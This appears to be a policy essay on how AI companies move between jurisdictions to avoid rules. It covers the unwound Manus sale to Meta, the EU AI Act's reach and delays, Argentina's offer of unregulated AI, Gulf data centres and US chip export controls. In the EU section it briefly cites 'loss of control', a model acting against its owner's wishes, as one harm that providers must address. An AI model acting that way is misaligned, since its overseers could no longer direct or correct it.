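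Beijing gave no reasons for blocking the sale, so others have had to infer them. Zhou suggests four: the transfer of important technology, the loss of data and skilled staff, the attempt to avoid Chinese rules by restructuring abroad, and the boost to an American competitor. Lawyers disagree about whether the technology was restricted. Withers reports the view that Manus's reasoning engine was probably on China's list of restricted exports. Chambers replies that the relevant entry limits several of its controls to technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages, and that no public evidence shows the entry covers Manus's technology.

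Beijing would have had these same reasons to block the sale to Meta even if Manus had always done exactly what its owner wanted. The reasons might have been stronger, since a reliable agent is worth more to a rival.

Beijing also had ways to enforce its order abroad. At least two of the founders were reportedly unable to leave China. Semafor suggests that Meta may have been reluctant to risk the billions of dollars it earns each year from advertisers in China. Tencent, one of the sellers, is a Chinese company. The same order might have had little effect on a start-up with foreign founders, no Chinese investors and a buyer with no Chinese revenue.

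### Taking the company apart again

Meta began by separating the two businesses. From the start of June 2026, it barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026).

Someone also had to buy Manus back. Its three founders considered putting in some of their own money and raising about $1 billion from outside investors, at a valuation of at least the $2 billion Meta had paid. They also discussed turning Manus into a Chinese joint venture and then listing it in Hong Kong. Li's *Tencent seeks control of Manus* (2026) reported that by July, Tencent was in talks to lead the buyback and become the largest shareholder. In August, Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported that Tencent and other original shareholders were buying Manus back from Meta.

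On 11 August Manus told some users to back up their data by 23 August. It planned to delete what they had generated since 29 December, the day the sale was announced, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus later said it had formally resumed independent operations under its founding team. According to Hindustan Times, Manus also promised to build products for the Chinese market, which it had abandoned a year earlier.

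Meta can give up its shares in Manus and delete files, but it is much harder to undo what its engineers learned in the months when the teams worked together. Meta had also already built much of Manus's technology into its own systems. Exit controls on AI companies may therefore need to take effect before a sale to keep technology at home.

### Which rule the founders avoided at each step

| Step | Rule avoided | Result |
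|---|---|---|
| Singapore company, about 2023 | No single rule; a foreign company makes it easier to raise foreign capital | Worked |
| Move of headquarters and staff, mid-2025 | American limits on investing in Chinese AI | Helped to make an American purchase possible |
| End of service in China, 2025 | Chinese registration of public AI services | Worked, at the cost of the Chinese market |
| Sale to Meta without a filing, December 2025 | Chinese review of foreign investment, and possibly technology-export rules | Failed after four months |

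Moving to Singapore helped Manus with the American rule, which depends largely on where a company is. China's review considered where the technology and the team had come from, which a company can't change by moving. The review worked as a late exit control, because Beijing reportedly let Manus leave and then blocked the founders' sale of the company.

The two countries' rules were hard to satisfy together. To attract American money, Manus had to reduce its ties to China, but the steps it took looked to Beijing like an attempt to take a Chinese asset out of the country. A founder who stayed in China would have avoided Beijing's objection but would still have had trouble raising American money.

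### Is Singapore still a way out?

Chinese founders have used Singapore for years to give their companies a more international identity, a practice known as "Singapore-washing". Some observers concluded that the Manus order had ended it. Mohan Belani, a technology entrepreneur in Singapore, told Semafor that founders had assumed going through Singapore would free them from China's requirements, and that the Manus case had shown they were wrong.

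Others blamed the way Manus handled the move, agreeing to sell to Meta less than six months after leaving China. Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Semafor that a move to Singapore was supposed to be a deliberate change in how a company operated, not a last-minute step. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called the sale "quite bold". On this reading, a company that built a real business in Singapore and stayed independent would still be safe.

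Chinese founders should stop moving to Singapore if Belani is right, but if Shao and Chan are, they should keep moving and avoid a quick sale to an American company.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese companies are retreating from foreign holding structures. After the block, the AI companies Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai were considering dismantling theirs, according to a report in The Information cited by Semafor. Hindustan Times reports that some prominent companies have since moved their holding companies from places such as the Cayman Islands to mainland China, presumably to win approval to go public.

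Chinese companies faced other pressures besides the Manus order. China's securities regulator had already turned against listing Chinese businesses in Hong Kong through foreign holding companies. In the first quarter of 2026 it reportedly cleared one such listing, down from about 20 in a comparable period of 2025. That drop came before the April order, so the order can't have caused it. Beijing had also reportedly told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Moonshot, to get approval before taking American capital.

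Stefanie Kam, a China specialist at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, writes in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia’s Regulatory Challenge* (RSIS, 2026) that a Chinese start-up she calls MicoMind, apparently MiroMind, distanced itself from American businesses after Beijing warned AI founders in March against transferring talent. This fits the view that Beijing objects more to a start-up's American ties than to its being based in Singapore, but one sentence about one company is weak evidence.

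By late 2026 Chinese founders were moving abroad again, if they had ever stopped. Hindustan Times reported that Singapore was still full of Chinese start-ups seeking a new identity, though their founders had become more discreet. More of the start-ups had both Chinese and foreign founders. Some founders were arriving with little more than an idea, giving up Chinese state grants to build their companies abroad from the start. One company registered in Singapore has Chinese and Singaporean leaders, while contractors in Chengdu, in south-western China, do most of the engineering.

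This is what we would expect from an exit control under the company model. Beijing can keep much more from leaving when a company like Moonshot has its researchers and models in China than when someone arrives in Singapore with a laptop and a plan. The Chengdu contractors might still give Beijing a claim, because they resemble the Chinese engineers who first built Manus.

The possible gains are large enough to tempt founders even if they expect trouble. The bosses of the Chengdu-linked company think it would be worth ten to fifteen times as much in America as in China. If a founder could sell for 100 at home or 1,000 to an American buyer, but would get nothing if Beijing blocked the American sale, trying to sell to the American would still pay more on average as long as the chance of a block was below 90%. Founders who fear being barred from leaving China, or whose relatives still live there,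 will consider more than money. Several new arrivals told Hindustan Times that they would not return because of reports that China had extended its travel restrictions on AI researchers and executives to their relatives.

The evidence so far favours Shao and Chan on moving, because founders are still doing it, although Hindustan Times describes individual founders and does not count how many have moved. Belani may be right about selling, since no prominent Chinese-founded AI company is known to have completed a sale to an American giant since April. It is hard to know how much of the movement is an attempt to escape rules, because the founders Hindustan Times describes wanted American capital and relief from a price war at home, and might have left whatever China's rules were.

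Many founders have stayed in China. A July 2026 *Financial Times* commentary, republished by CNA as *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars*, argued that more Chinese entrepreneurs now saw greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. Moonshot has since raised private money at a valuation of about $50 billion and is preparing to list in Hong Kong, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*. But shares of Z.AI and MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies already listed there, have fallen by more than 80% from their 2026 highs. If the market remains that weak, founders will find staying less attractive, whatever Beijing does to the rules.

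### China's draft controls on AI exports

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large language models, agents and chip designs. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reported that the draft would restrict exports of a model's core technology if the model was trained on data that China considers important to national security and either has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or ranks among the world's ten best on certain measures. The draft would not cover open-source technology that is already public.

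The October list was a draft, open for a month of comments, although Hindustan Times writes that China has "passed laws" banning such exports. The requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies in advance did take effect at once. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that this includes a transfer of Chinese technology to a foreign owner or controller. A company with listed technology that wanted to repeat the Manus sale would therefore have to tell the government first, so Beijing would not have to recover technology that a buyer had already absorbed.

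The Commerce Ministry defended the draft on safety grounds, citing the risk that non-state groups would use AI to attack critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. Both concerns are reasonable, and a regulator can't easily supervise a model abroad. But a Chinese provider that runs a restricted model on its own servers overseas could qualify for an automatic licence, even though Beijing would find that model no easier to control than any other model abroad. The exemption makes more sense if the government's main worry is foreign ownership, and it resembles the American chip rule's waiver for companies with American headquarters.

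### Singapore between two governments

Singapore gains from the rivalry between the United States and China as long as both sides trust it. It offers founders quick visas, access to global capital and a government aligned with neither Washington nor Beijing. ByteDance occupies one of its prime office towers, and the fashion retailer Shein moved its headquarters there. Manus, which was registered in Singapore, also brought jobs and prestige until Beijing overturned its sale.

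In November 2026, Singapore's government responded to allegations that Chinese companies had used the country to obtain restricted American chips. It said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, including export controls, according to The Standard's *Singapore in damage control after Nvidia scandal exposes China loophole*. That principle would be awkward to apply to Manus. The company's move may have helped it get around an American investment rule, and its sale ran into a Chinese one, but it is hard to see what Singapore could have done except turn away a promising employer.

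Kam thinks Southeast Asian governments should ask more questions before they welcome such companies. Her proposed checklist covers who really owns and directs a company, where its technology was developed, how it obtains chips and whether its staff still owe duties to a foreign state. She wants the region's governments to adopt it together. If Singapore applied it alone, a founder who disliked the questions could move the company to Malaysia or Thailand.

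## The European Union's AI Act: rules that apply wherever the company sits

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act depend on where a company sells its AI or where people use the results, so a founder who dislikes the Act gains much less by moving than one who leaves Singapore for Malaysia to avoid Singapore's questions. To avoid the Act's duties, a company has to give up European customers, at least for a while, or change its product, its corporate structure or the law.

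### How the Act covers companies outside Europe

Under Article 2 of the AI Act, a provider (roughly, the company that develops an AI system or model and releases it under its own name) must comply if it puts the product on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, must comply if they are in the EU. Providers and deployers elsewhere must also comply "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*).

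*Recital 22*, one of the introductory paragraphs that give the reasons for the Act, explains this output test. A European company could send data to a contractor abroad, who would run an AI system and send back the results. The system would never reach the EU market, so without the test the Act would not apply.

Suppose a Berlin company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. If the company moves its headquarters to Singapore but keeps selling to a bank in Madrid, it has the same duties as before because it is still putting the software on the EU market. If it then stops supplying the software and runs it only on servers in Singapore, the Act still applies under the output test, because the bank sends over applicants' CVs and uses the resulting ranking in Madrid. As in the company model, the company has paid to move and must still pay to comply.

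The test is less clear when output reaches Europe by accident. An American consultant might use AI to write a report for a client in Chicago, who forwards it to an office in Paris. Article 2 seems to cover the consultant, because somebody uses the output in the EU. Recital 22 uses the narrower phrase "intended to be used", which would exclude the consultant. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) describes the difference as slight but material. Only the article is binding, though courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles.

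Location still matters for some companies. A call centre in Lisbon that uses AI to serve only American customers must comply as a deployer in the EU, and could avoid this by moving to Morocco. The Act gives a laboratory little reason to move its researchers out of Paris, because Article 2 exempts the development and testing of AI before release, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Companies also gain little by training a model abroad. Under Recital 106, a provider that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must have a policy for respecting EU copyright law wherever it trained the model, which partly closes the gap that Google Books used.

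### What the Commission can do to model providers

Providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test a model and order the provider to fix problems. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

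The Commission can fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and for a start-up it could exceed several years' revenue. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* includes withholding documents and refusing access to a model among the grounds for a fine, so a provider can't avoid one by keeping the evidence to itself.

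The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. The lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Office sent one set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In another, it asked providers, including developers of some of the most advanced models, about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and how these had affected the EU.

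Most of the AI Act would still have a purpose if every AI system did what its owner wanted, although the Commission would have had fewer incidents to ask about. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control. Of these, only loss of control requires a model to act against its owner's wishes. Software that unfairly rejects older job applicants may also be doing what its owner asked.

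It is uncertain how far the Commission will use its strongest powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November, researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, which suggests that the Commission had only asked questions so far.

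Pressure from the United States may also make enforcement harder. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). So a company that can't escape a market-based rule by moving may still be able to count on its home government to threaten the regulator.

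### The Brussels effect

Whether companies will follow the AI Act worldwide depends on five conditions that Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect, sets out in *The Brussels Effect* (2020):

| Condition | Does the AI Act meet it? |
|---|---|
| The market is too large for companies to give up | Yes, for most large companies |
| Regulators have the skill and power to enforce the rules | They have the power, but few staff |
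| The rules are stricter than those elsewhere | Often, though China's registration rules are stricter about public release |
| Companies can't escape by moving | Mostly, because of Article 2 |
| One version for the world is cheaper than several | It depends on the duty |

The last condition is the hardest to judge. Suppose that following a European rule in the rest of the world would cost a company 20 in extra work and lost sales. The company will follow the rule everywhere if a separate European version would cost 50 to build and maintain, but it will build the separate version if that would cost only 5.

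Duties that concern the model itself tend to spread beyond Europe. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities has no reason to test only the European copy, and once it publishes a summary of its training data, Americans can read it too. But a company that must tell users they are talking to a machine can show that notice only in Europe, at almost no cost.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung thought the Brussels effect was especially likely for the high-risk systems of large American technology companies. The Act's duties for those systems have not taken effect, so the prediction is untested. Lancieri and colleagues instead expected countries to insist on their own rules.

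Companies reacted in two ways to the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its customers worldwide. Facebook put about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America beyond the law's reach by changing its terms so that their contracts were with its American company instead of its Irish one, Reuters reported in April 2018. The law would have covered these users only through the Irish company. Facebook had no similar way to remove users who lived in Europe.

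### Launching late or not at all

Companies can also keep a product out of Europe, either permanently or until they have dealt with the rules. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had raised questions. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. The first features reached iPhone users in the US that October and those in Europe about five months later.

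Meta went further in July 2024, when it said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. When it released Llama 3.2 in September, the licence gave people living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there no rights to the multimodal versions. European consumers could still use products that other companies built with the models. The licence gave European developers a reason to leave the EU that the AI Act does not, because a start-up that moved its main office to London would qualify for it.

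These cases show that companies will delay or withhold AI products in Europe, but they do not show that the AI Act is the cause. They all happened before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began, and the companies mostly blamed privacy or competition law. A five-month delay costs a company far less than leaving the European market for good, so we should expect many more late launches than permanent withdrawals.

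### Restructuring to avoid the Act

Some companies may try to obey the wording of the Act while defeating its purpose. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", because it falls between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They divide it into three kinds: keeping a product outside the Act's scope, fitting it into an exemption, or getting it into a category with lighter duties. The same problem has arisen under other laws. Japan, for example, killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

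Compliance is expensive enough to make avoiding the Act tempting. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or as much as 17% on top of development costs. But the maximum fine for breaching most high-risk duties is 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*. A company facing a possible €15 million fine would do better to spend €400,000 on compliance unless it thought the chance of being fined was below about 2.7%. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the Act by 2025, and drew many of their examples from other laws.

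Under the July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, the AI Office now supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model, even if one company made the model and another in the same group made the system. A group therefore usually can't choose its supervisor by dividing the work between subsidiaries.

### Choosing a regulatory sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before putting it on the market. Every EU member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. The original deadline was a year earlier.

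*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) warns that national regulators may interpret the Act differently and that companies may then choose among them, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". Governments have a reason to encourage this because an early sandbox can attract AI businesses. Ahern also cites studies of financial technology that found more venture investment where countries had introduced sandboxes, though those countries may also have been attracting investors for other reasons.

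Companies have less to gain from shopping around for a sandbox than the term suggests. A sandbox can't suspend the Act's rules, and completing one doesn't create a legal presumption that a product complies. The main benefits are free advice and, under Article 57, protection from fines under the Act for participants who follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith. Those benefits might justify opening a small office in another member state, but hardly moving a headquarters there. The July amendments also let the AI Office open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, and they add governance to the common rules that the Commission must write for sandboxes. If those rules work, sandboxes will differ less from country to country.

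### Do the rules drive AI companies out of Europe?

IO+'s *European tech exodus* (2026) describes four technology companies that left Europe, avoided it or threatened to leave. None of these cases is clear evidence against the AI Act. Remote, which helps companies hire staff abroad, chose San Francisco over the Netherlands in 2019, five years before the Act entered into force. Signal threatened to leave over plans to scan private messages, and Cloudflare threatened to leave Italy over an anti-piracy system.

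Bird, a Dutch maker of business messaging software, announced a move in February 2025, and was the only one to do so after the Act became law. It blamed overregulation, but Reuters reported that it also cited difficulty hiring skilled staff. Founders' explanations deserve some weight, but blaming regulation also puts pressure on governments to loosen it.

A company that moves to the United States but keeps its European customers is still subject to the Act, so it must be moving for other reasons, such as investors, staff, American customers or relief from European employment law. Start-ups have a better case for blaming the Act, because a start-up with European customers has to comply from its first sale, while one that begins in America and sells only to Americans can put off complying until it is large enough to afford it.

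European companies were moving to the United States before the AI Act was proposed. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, reported in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) that Europe produced 147 "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, between 2008 and 2021, and that 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The Commission proposed the Act only in April 2021, so the Act can explain few of those moves, if any.

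Capital is a stronger explanation. Draghi put the EU's share of venture capital funds raised worldwide at 5%, compared with 52% for the United States. A start-up that needs hundreds of millions for chips and researchers will find far more investors in California, whatever the EU's rules are. Bradford, in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), blames Europe's lag mainly on its fragmented market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent.

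Energy probably matters less to the choice of headquarters. Draghi found that European companies paid two to three times American electricity prices, which is a serious problem for anyone building a data centre, but a start-up can rent computing power from abroad without moving. As for staff, Siddhi Pal's *Where Is Europe's AI Workforce Coming From?* (2024) found about 30% more AI professionals per person in Europe than in the United States. Europe struggles to keep them, and American salaries are an obvious reason for leaving.

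These figures don't rule out regulation as a cause of exits. Draghi thought that the EU's technology rules were too numerous and too complicated, and some investors may stay away because of them. But the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and kept its headquarters in Paris. This suggests that a European AI company can stay if it can raise the money. The Act seems to be a small cause of exits so far, although its most expensive duties have not yet taken effect.

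### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package of changes to EU digital laws. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It delayed the start for those uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

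The delay lets companies avoid some duties by launching early. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting those duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring system that goes on sale in November 2027 could have a lasting advantage over one that goes on sale in January 2028. A company that has to keep improving its product would soon lose that advantage.

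The EU's official explanation is that the technical standards were not ready. These standards turn the Act's general requirements into detailed instructions, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline, and many countries were late in setting up the authorities to supervise the rules. Without the standards or the authorities, a careful company might spend heavily on compliance and still not know whether it had done enough.

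The other explanation is that the EU feared falling behind countries with lighter rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, partly to stay competitive. The Commission refused that week, then proposed a delay four months later. American officials also criticised European technology rules throughout the year. The Omnibus mentions competitiveness as a reason for simplifying the rules on AI in regulated products, but doesn't give foreign competition as a reason for the delay. This omission is only weak evidence against the explanation, since a legislature would have little reason to put such a motive in writing.

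The EU's choice of what to delay fits the official explanation better. It postponed the duties that depended on missing standards, but the Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule, even though competition with American and Chinese companies is fiercest there. The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. If the EU had mainly wanted to match America's lighter rules, it would have had little reason to keep that schedule or add those bans.

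The delay gives companies more relief than the missing standards alone required. The Commission had proposed that the duties start by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest, and sooner if the standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, so companies will get the full delay even if the standards arrive early. Fixed dates are, however, easier to plan around.

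Late standards therefore seem to be the main reason for the delay, and fear of competition probably made politicians more willing to extend it and to simplify other duties at the same time. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, competition will be the more convincing explanation.

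## Host countries with lighter rules and the American chip licences they need

While the EU was deciding how much of its AI Act to postpone, President Javier Milei was promising to leave AI unregulated in Argentina. He made such an offer in the *Financial Times* in June 2026, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026). In September he pledged at the United Nations not to regulate AI "preventively", according to Bubola and Politi's *Javier Milei promociona a Argentina como un refugio sin reglas*. In October he told the US Chamber of Commerce, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence," according to KSL's *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven at the end of the world*.

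Companies that might move to a country with lighter rules also need electricity, financing and advanced chips. American companies design most of those chips, and the US government decides where they may be exported.

### What Argentina has offered and what it has enacted

By early December 2026 no Argentine law backed Milei's promise. Argentina had no general AI act, but a later government could pass one. Congress had not enacted either of the two bills that would change the law in companies' favour.

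Article 14 of the government's draft of a new company law, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), creates the "automated company", which has no employees and does its ordinary business through AI agents or other autonomous software. The article does not exempt the AI from other laws, and it makes the company liable, with its own assets, for damage its agents cause.

Those assets may be small. Suppose an automated company holds $10,000 and its agents cause $1 million of damage. The draft limits the owners' losses to what they agreed to invest, so the victims would normally recover only $10,000. A judge could hold the owners liable if they had used the company to break the law, but under the draft judges should do so sparingly. According to legal commentary cited by The Next Web (2026), a director who configures or supervises the AI would still be answerable. Such a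 director might be hard to find, though. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the bill as filed let AI agents replace people on the board.

The bill reached the Senate on 1 June. In August the leader of Milei's senators said the bloc would require automated companies to have humans responsible for them. That did not win enough support, and in September senators from several parties said privately that they would not back the idea, according to Río Negro's *La alerta global por la IA llegó al Congreso*.

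The other bill, known as the Super RIGI, would offer tax breaks for investments above $1 billion in new industries, including AI data centres. It would tax their profits at 15%, compared with 25% under the existing scheme for large investments (the RIGI) and 35% for ordinary companies, according to La Nación's *Estas son las industrias que podrán acceder al Súper RIGI*. The lower house passed it in June by 130 votes to 106. Senate committees approved an amended version on 20 November, as Impacto Castex's *El Senado dictaminó el Súper RIGI y modificó el proyecto* reported, but the full Senate had yet to vote. If the Senate passes the amended version, the bill must return to the lower house.

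The Super RIGI might protect light AI rules better than Milei's speeches do. It would bar Argentina for 30 years from applying new tax, currency, economic or environmental laws to an approved project if they reduced its profits, and it would let investors take disputes to foreign tribunals. If a later government limited the size of AI models, the owner of an approved data centre could argue that the limit was an economic law and did not apply to the project. *La Libertad Avanza maquilló el dictamen del Súper RIGI*, published by El Destape, an outlet hostile to Milei, objects to this loss of control.

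So far the investment consists mostly of plans:

| Project | Planned size | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Sur Energy, Patagonia | Up to $25 billion and 500 megawatts (MW) | Letter of intent, signed October 2025 |
| Pampa Energía, Neuquén province | Up to 500 MW | Looking for developers |
| Green Capital, Chubut province | $3 billion | Land leased, no customer yet, construction from about 2028 |
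| Unblock Energy, Patagonia | Several hundred MW | A 12 MW site is running |

OpenAI's letter came with no exact site or start date, according to Swissinfo's *OpenAI planea construir un mega centro de datos en la Patagonia argentina*. Pampa hoped to reach its first agreements by the end of 2026, but investors wanted to start with a 20 to 40 MW pilot, according to Cyprus Mail's *Tech explores Argentina's Patagonia for mega data centers* (2026). The 12 MW site is about a fortieth the size of OpenAI's plan. It runs on gas that an oil field would otherwise burn off, according to Búsqueda's *Milei quiere atraer centros de datos a la estepa patagónica*.

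### Money and power in the Gulf

The Gulf states have attracted much larger projects. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5,000 MW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, ten times the size of OpenAI's Patagonian plan. The Emirati company G42 is building the first 1,000 MW for OpenAI and its partners. Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, in the same week, and Nvidia agreed to supply it with an initial 18,000 of its newest chips.

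Argentina hopes foreigners will pay for its data centres, while the Gulf governments can fund their own and others abroad. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, was among the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme in the United States, and has also invested in OpenAI.

The Gulf's rules are permissive, since neither country has anything like the AI Act. Saudi Arabia's most original offer is its draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, which would let some data centres on Saudi soil operate under a foreign state's law. A German company could store data in Riyadh and be certain that German rules applied. Argentina offers less certainty. A senior official in Milei's government told the Associated Press, in a story KSL carried, that companies were waiting for rules on training AI with copyrighted works and sending personal data abroad.

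The Gulf states had money, power and friendly rules, but they still had to wait for chips. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Six months later the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that recent American licences also required the UAE to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent at home. It calculates that such terms would double the price of the hardware for other countries. That overstates the cost, because the investor would own part of an American data centre in return. Still, few governments outside the Gulf could afford the investment.

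### What lighter rules are worth to a data centre

Milei's offer of lighter AI rules would free companies from very little. Moving lets a company escape only the rules that depend on location, and very few AI rules of that kind apply to a data centre that trains models. Other rules would still apply after a move, so a model trained in Patagonia would face the same rules in Paris or Shanghai as one trained in Texas.

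Developers can, however, avoid rules about land, water and electricity by building elsewhere. After the American midterm elections in November, in which voters approved referendums to curb data centres, Unblock Energy's founder told the *Financial Times* that potential American investors and customers had flooded him with calls, according to Búsqueda's translation. Patagonia has far fewer residents who might object, though a group in the city of Trelew already campaigns against the projects. The lower-house version of the Super RIGI didn't require companies to disclose their energy and water use, but the Senate version would at least make them submit a technical study showing that they won't endanger local supplies.

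By a rough calculation, a 500 MW data centre running all year uses 4.38 million megawatt-hours, so electricity that is $10 per megawatt-hour cheaper saves about $44 million. If the centre makes a taxable profit of $200 million, cutting the tax rate from 25% to 15% saves $20 million. But if the project costs $25 billion and lenders charge one percentage point more because they don't trust Argentina, the extra cost is $250 million a year, nearly four times the two savings combined.

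Argentina's history of inflation and default deters investors more than its AI rules attract them. Some are waiting for the 2027 presidential election, since Milei could lose and his successor could undo his reforms. Meanwhile, Amazon is building data centres in Chile, whose Congress has been debating an AI bill modelled partly on Europe's, and Google is building in Uruguay.

Lighter rules could matter more to businesses that use AI in the host country, such as driverless taxis or automated companies, because the host's law does apply to them. Argentines would also bear most of the risk from these businesses. Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist at the National University of Córdoba, compares this to drug companies testing medicines in poor countries when they could not test them in rich ones.

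### Ships and their flags

In shipping, countries can attract a lot of business with light rules alone. The country where a merchant ship is registered sets its rules on safety, crew and taxes, and some countries register foreign-owned ships for a fee. In 1922 the owners of two American liners moved them to Panama's register so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Today Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, although their citizens own very little of it.

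Coastal countries eventually responded with rules that applied to every ship in their ports. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker flying Liberia's flag, spilled its oil off Brittany. In 1982 European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 phased out single-hulled tankers in American waters. An owner could still register in Liberia, but had to meet these standards to deliver oil to Rotterdam or Houston. Similarly, a developer in Patagonia must follow the AI Act to sell in Madrid.

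The comparison with shipping fails partly because a data centre is much harder to move than a ship's registration. A shipowner changes flags by filing papers, and the ship need never visit Liberia. A data centre costs billions and can't leave if the next government changes the rules, so its owner has much more reason to care about political stability. The comparison also fails because a shipowner can buy from yards in China, South Korea or Japan and register the ship almost anywhere, while the operator of an advanced data centre has few alternatives to chips that the United States controls.

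### The AI Diffusion Framework

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a plan for deciding how much advanced AI each country could host. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion worked in five steps:

1. **It sorted countries into three tiers.** The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan and Britain, faced few restrictions. China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes could not buy advanced chips. About 120 countries fell in between, among them Argentina, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Singapore and Poland.
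2. **It let small orders through.** A buyer in the middle tier could import up to about 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, without a licence.
3. **It limited larger orders by country.** Ordinary buyers in each middle-tier country could import about 50,000 H100s between them, or 100,000 if their government reached an agreement with Washington.
4. **It gave approved data-centre operators more room.** A middle-tier company that met strict security requirements could buy up to 320,000 H100s over two years. An approved company from the top tier could build in most countries without a licence for each shipment, but it could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies had to keep at least half at home.
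5. **It controlled model weights.** Exporting the weights of an unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 calculations would require a licence for most destinations. The rule exempted published weights.

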